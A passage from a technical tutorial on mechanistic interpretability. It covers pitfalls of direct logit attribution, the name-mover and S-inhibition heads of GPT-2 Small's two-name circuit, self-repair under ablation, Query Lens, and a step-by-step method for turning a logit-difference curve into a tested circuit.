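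$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2} .$$

For head L0H2, this ratio is about 1 from layer 0 until the attention block of layer 2, which lowers it to 0.12. Six of that block's eight heads write roughly the opposite of L0H2's output. When the researchers removed L0H2's output from what these heads copy, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the six heads are responding to that output and not opposing it by coincidence.

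Attribution counts everything L0H2 wrote towards that head's score and counts the removal towards the scores of the erasing heads. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", GELU-4L gives "bottom" a logit 1.07 higher than "top", and L0H2 appears to contribute to that difference. But when Janiak and colleagues gave L0H2 unrelated text as input, its attribution hardly changed, so it favours "bottom" whether or not the text mentions a cupboard. They had searched for words with this property, and they built three more prompts of the same kind. On all four prompts, giving unrelated text to other high-scoring heads strongly changed those heads' attributions.

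A late rise can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose an early head adds −2 to "la" minus "le" on every prompt, and a head in layer 20 removes it. The curve rises by 2 at layer 20 and attribution gives that head +2, but neither reflects any evidence for "la". Comparing prompts that call for different answers would reveal this, because the rise would be just as large before a masculine noun. Janiak and colleagues recommend such comparisons, together with activation patching. The name movers pass both checks. The demonstration concerns one head in a very small model, so it doesn't show how often attribution goes wrong this way.

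### The heads that decide where to look

Since a name mover copies whichever name it attends to, the choice between "Mary" and "John" depends on its attention. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the path patching, this time with the name movers' queries as the destination. This identified four heads, L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. They attend from the last position to the second "John" and write a signal that makes the name movers attend less to the first "John". The researchers call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject.

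Some invented numbers show why these heads hardly appear on the curve. Suppose a name mover adds 6 logits to a name, multiplied by its attention weight on that name. With a weight of 0.35 on each name, it adds 2.1 to both, and the logit difference stays at 0. If the S-inhibition heads change the weights to 0.6 for "Mary" and 0.1 for "John", it adds 3.6 to "Mary" and 0.6 to "John". The curve jumps by 3 at layer 9, although the signal that caused the jump was already there after layer 8. That signal only has to affect the name mover's query, so it doesn't need to point towards "Mary" in the unembedding matrix.

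Wang and colleagues also worked out what the signal contains. One part gives the position of the first "John" and the other gives the name itself. They copied in the outputs of the S-inhibition heads from altered sentences, in which one or both parts were wrong, and found that the logit difference was roughly

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T .$$

Here $P$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the other name's position. $T$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. Reversing both parts changed the measured difference from 3.55 to −3.16. The heads in layers 7 and 8 can therefore reverse the answer without changing how the name movers work.

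Earlier in the circuit, heads in the first seven layers detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Some attend directly to the first "John". Others are induction heads, the kind that continues A B C A B with C, and the model uses them here to recognize the repetition.

TransformerLens shows the same route with simpler patching, which copies states between prompts in which John gives the bag and prompts in which Mary does. Copying the state at the second mention of the subject nearly restores the right answer up to layer 7, and copying the state at the last position does so after layer 8. So by the start of layer 9, the last position already holds the information that determines the answer, although most of the rise happens later.

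The tutorial then patched each head's copied content and its attention pattern separately. Only the copied content mattered for the important heads in layers 7 and 8, while only the attention pattern mattered for the late heads. This is an easy way to test the third premise, because if a late head's output changes only when its attention moves, something earlier in the model moved it.

A late component may also convert a choice that earlier layers have already made into output form. The "an" neuron in GPT-2 Large is probably an example, since the input that activates it builds up over about fifteen layers.

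Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* that some late heads create a signal rather than only relaying one. They asked models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and found two important heads in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers. They plotted the states before and after that layer along the two directions in which the states vary most. The "Yes" and "No" prompts were mixed together before the layer and clearly separated after it, a change the researchers attribute to the two heads.

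The plot is weak evidence for that, because a signal that accounts for little of the variation wouldn't show up in two dimensions. Path patching in the same paper also showed that an earlier head, L20H12, feeds both of the heads in layer 24. Probing the earlier states at every token position would be a better test. The evidence that the heads affect the answer is stronger. Adding a head's main output direction to its output, or subtracting it, shifted the preference for "Yes" almost in proportion to the amount and often reversed the answer.

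### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages over sentences with unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads compensated. They identified eight of these, which they called backup name movers. The negative heads also lowered the right name's logit by less, and L10H7 even began to raise it.

This is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

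$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta_{\text{total}} - \Delta_{\text{direct}} ,$$

where $\Delta_{\text{total}}$ is the change in the correct token's logit when they ablate a head, and $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ is the change in what the head itself adds. If a head adds 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused the self-repair. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer at a time on factual prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit also lowered it less. Around the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70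 percent of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They found self-repair in many later heads, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. No fixed correction can therefore recover a head's true contribution from an ablation result.

Perhaps 30 percent of the repair comes from the final normalization. Removing a head's output usually makes the state shorter, so the divisor falls from $S$ to $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more:

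$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{direct}} ,$$

where $z$ is the original logit. Suppose that $z$ is 15, the head added 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so more than half of the loss disappears without any response from a later head or MLP. Logit differences suffer much less from this, as noted earlier, because they are usually much smaller than the logits themselves.

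A small ablation effect is thus poor evidence that a component does nothing in the intact model. A negative attribution is also poor evidence that a component works against the correct answer, since removing the pronoun heads mentioned earlier weakened the model's preference for the correct answer. Testing components one at a time can also hide their joint importance. When Wang and colleagues knocked out any single MLP after the first in GPT-2 Small, the model still chose the right name, but it failed when they knocked out all of them.

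The fourth premise contains two claims. Path patching shows that GPT-2 Small uses its name movers when they are present, but the model can also perform nearly as well without them. Explaining the curve requires the first claim, whereas stopping the model from naming Mary requires knowing about the backup heads that take over when the name movers are removed.

### How complete the circuit is

When Wang and colleagues kept the circuit's 26 attention heads and the MLPs intact but replaced the output of every other head with an average, the logit difference kept 87 percent of its size. A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and checks that the two still behave alike. They did for random sets of heads and for whole groups such as the name movers. But a search for the worst case found sets for which the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, nearly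 as much as the original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out something that the model can use when those heads are removed.

Knowing the circuit let Wang and colleagues predict a new kind of mistake. If the model avoids "John" because that name occurs twice, repeating "Mary" too should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives away the milk. The wrong name then scored higher 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 percent, so the extra length wasn't the cause. The researchers concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

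Much of the mechanism carries over to other models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced it through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, as the models learned the task or just before. Later in training, different heads sometimes took over a role, but the procedure stayed the same. The procedure tended to require more components in larger models.

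The shape of the late curve may carry over less well between models, because the same type of head can lower the curve in one model and raise it in another. In GPT-2 Small, heads that suppress already predicted tokens lower the right name's score. In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues found that this type of head lowers the wrong name's score, because both names already score high and the wrong one occurs more often.

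For other tasks, the circuit varies more between model families. Bhardia and colleagues found a similar arrangement of late heads in all the Qwen models they tested. In Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, information about which number was larger appeared much earlier and was spread over more components. Every model answered at least 98 percent of the questions correctly.

### Methods that follow indirect effects

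The logit lens and direct logit attribution leave out indirect effects, which can be large. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found that, on multiple-choice questions, the total effects of components in a Chinchilla model correlated only somewhat with their direct effects. One component acted mainly through later heads that promote the correct letter.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, add these indirect effects to the logit lens. Their method reads single sparse-autoencoder features, not whole states, so it doesn't produce a layer curve. If a feature adds the vector $v$ to the stream after layer $\ell$, its scores are

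$$W_U\,\big[(I + M_L)(I + A_L)\cdots(I + M_{\ell+1})(I + A_{\ell+1})\big]\,v ,$$

where $A_k$ and $M_k$ contain the first derivatives of layer $k$'s attention block and MLP, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every route from the feature to the output. The term $v$ is the direct route, and the logit lens keeps only that one. A term such as $M_5 v$ goes through the MLP of layer 5, and $M_9 A_7 v$ goes through two blocks. The Jacobian lens uses derivatives of the same kind but averages them over many prompts, while Query Lens takes them from a particular input.

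For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the logit lens gives fragments such as "ried" and "stru", while Query Lens gives "forestry", "deforestation" and "forests".

To test whether such lists are right, Lee and colleagues strengthened each feature on neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and recorded the 25 tokens whose rank rose most. In GPT-2 Small, the top 25 tokens from Query Lens included 15.2 percent of these tokens, compared with 12.6 percent for the logit lens. Query Lens also did better in the other three models, and its relative advantage was larger for features in earlier layers. The gains are modest, and the lists still omit most of the tokens a feature promotes.

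A second version of the method works backwards to find the input tokens that activate a feature. It improved much more, reaching 39 percent in GPT-2 Small, compared with 12 percent for the better of two logit-lens versions.

Query Lens doesn't replace ablation, because derivatives describe small changes and may miss a backup head that responds only when a name mover is removed.

Another method, used by Dunefsky and Cohan (2024), works backwards from the logit difference. Let $d$ be the output direction for "she" minus "he". A head that copies $W_O W_V x$ from another position adds $d \cdot W_O W_V x = (W_V^\top W_O^\top d)\cdot x$ to the difference. The vector in parentheses is the direction to look for at that other position, before the head has moved anything. Repeating the step gives directions for earlier heads, and using first derivatives extends the method to MLPs.

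This approach treats the attention weights as constants. In the two-name task, it could trace "Mary" from its own position through L9H9 to the output, but it would not capture the S-inhibition heads, which work by changing those weights. The derivatives in Query Lens include changes in attention.

Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, describes a way to explain attention more directly, by splitting a head's attention score into interactions between features at the two positions. In a rhyming text, a head at "gleam" attends to the line break after "dream", mainly because a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matches one for a line break after an "ee" sound. *Every Component is a Lookup* (2026) traces whole paths from a single run and labels each step by whether it goes through a head's query, key or value. Its test case is again the choice between the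 two names.

### From a curve to a circuit

The order of the following steps matters, because each one rules out an error that would spoil the next.

1. **Plot the logit difference on matched prompts.** Use pairs that call for opposite answers, one divisor for all layers, and individual curves as well as the average. If the rise follows the correct answer, one can say that the preference becomes readable in output form at that layer. The choice itself may be older.
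2. **Split the rise by component.** Direct logit attribution shows which heads and MLPs push the difference up, and which push against it. This supports a claim about what they write, as long as the amounts change with the correct answer.
3. **Check for erasure.** Compare each component's output with what earlier components wrote. If it points the opposite way, and stops doing so when one hides the earlier output from it, the component is removing old content. Otherwise it is reasonable to call it a writer.
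4. **Patch the writers between matched prompts.** Do this once with later components held fixed and once with them free to respond. A change in the first case confirms a direct effect. A change in the second shows that the component's output makes a difference to the answer in the working model.
5. **Find out what controls the writers.** Patch their queries, keys and values separately, then look for the earlier heads and positions that supply them. Only this step supports a claim about where the model makes the choice, and one may have to repeat it several times.
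6. **Ablate the writers, first singly and then together.** Afterwards, repeat the attribution to see what has changed. A large loss shows that the model needs them, provided the ablation hasn't caused general damage. A small loss shows only that it can cope without them.
7. **Test the whole circuit.** Keep the circuit and ablate the rest, remove the same parts from the circuit and from the full model, and use the circuit to predict errors on new prompts. Success justifies saying that this circuit carries out this task in this model, to the extent that the scores show.
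8. **Repeat the work in another model family.** Until then, the claim covers only the models tested, even if others give the same answers.
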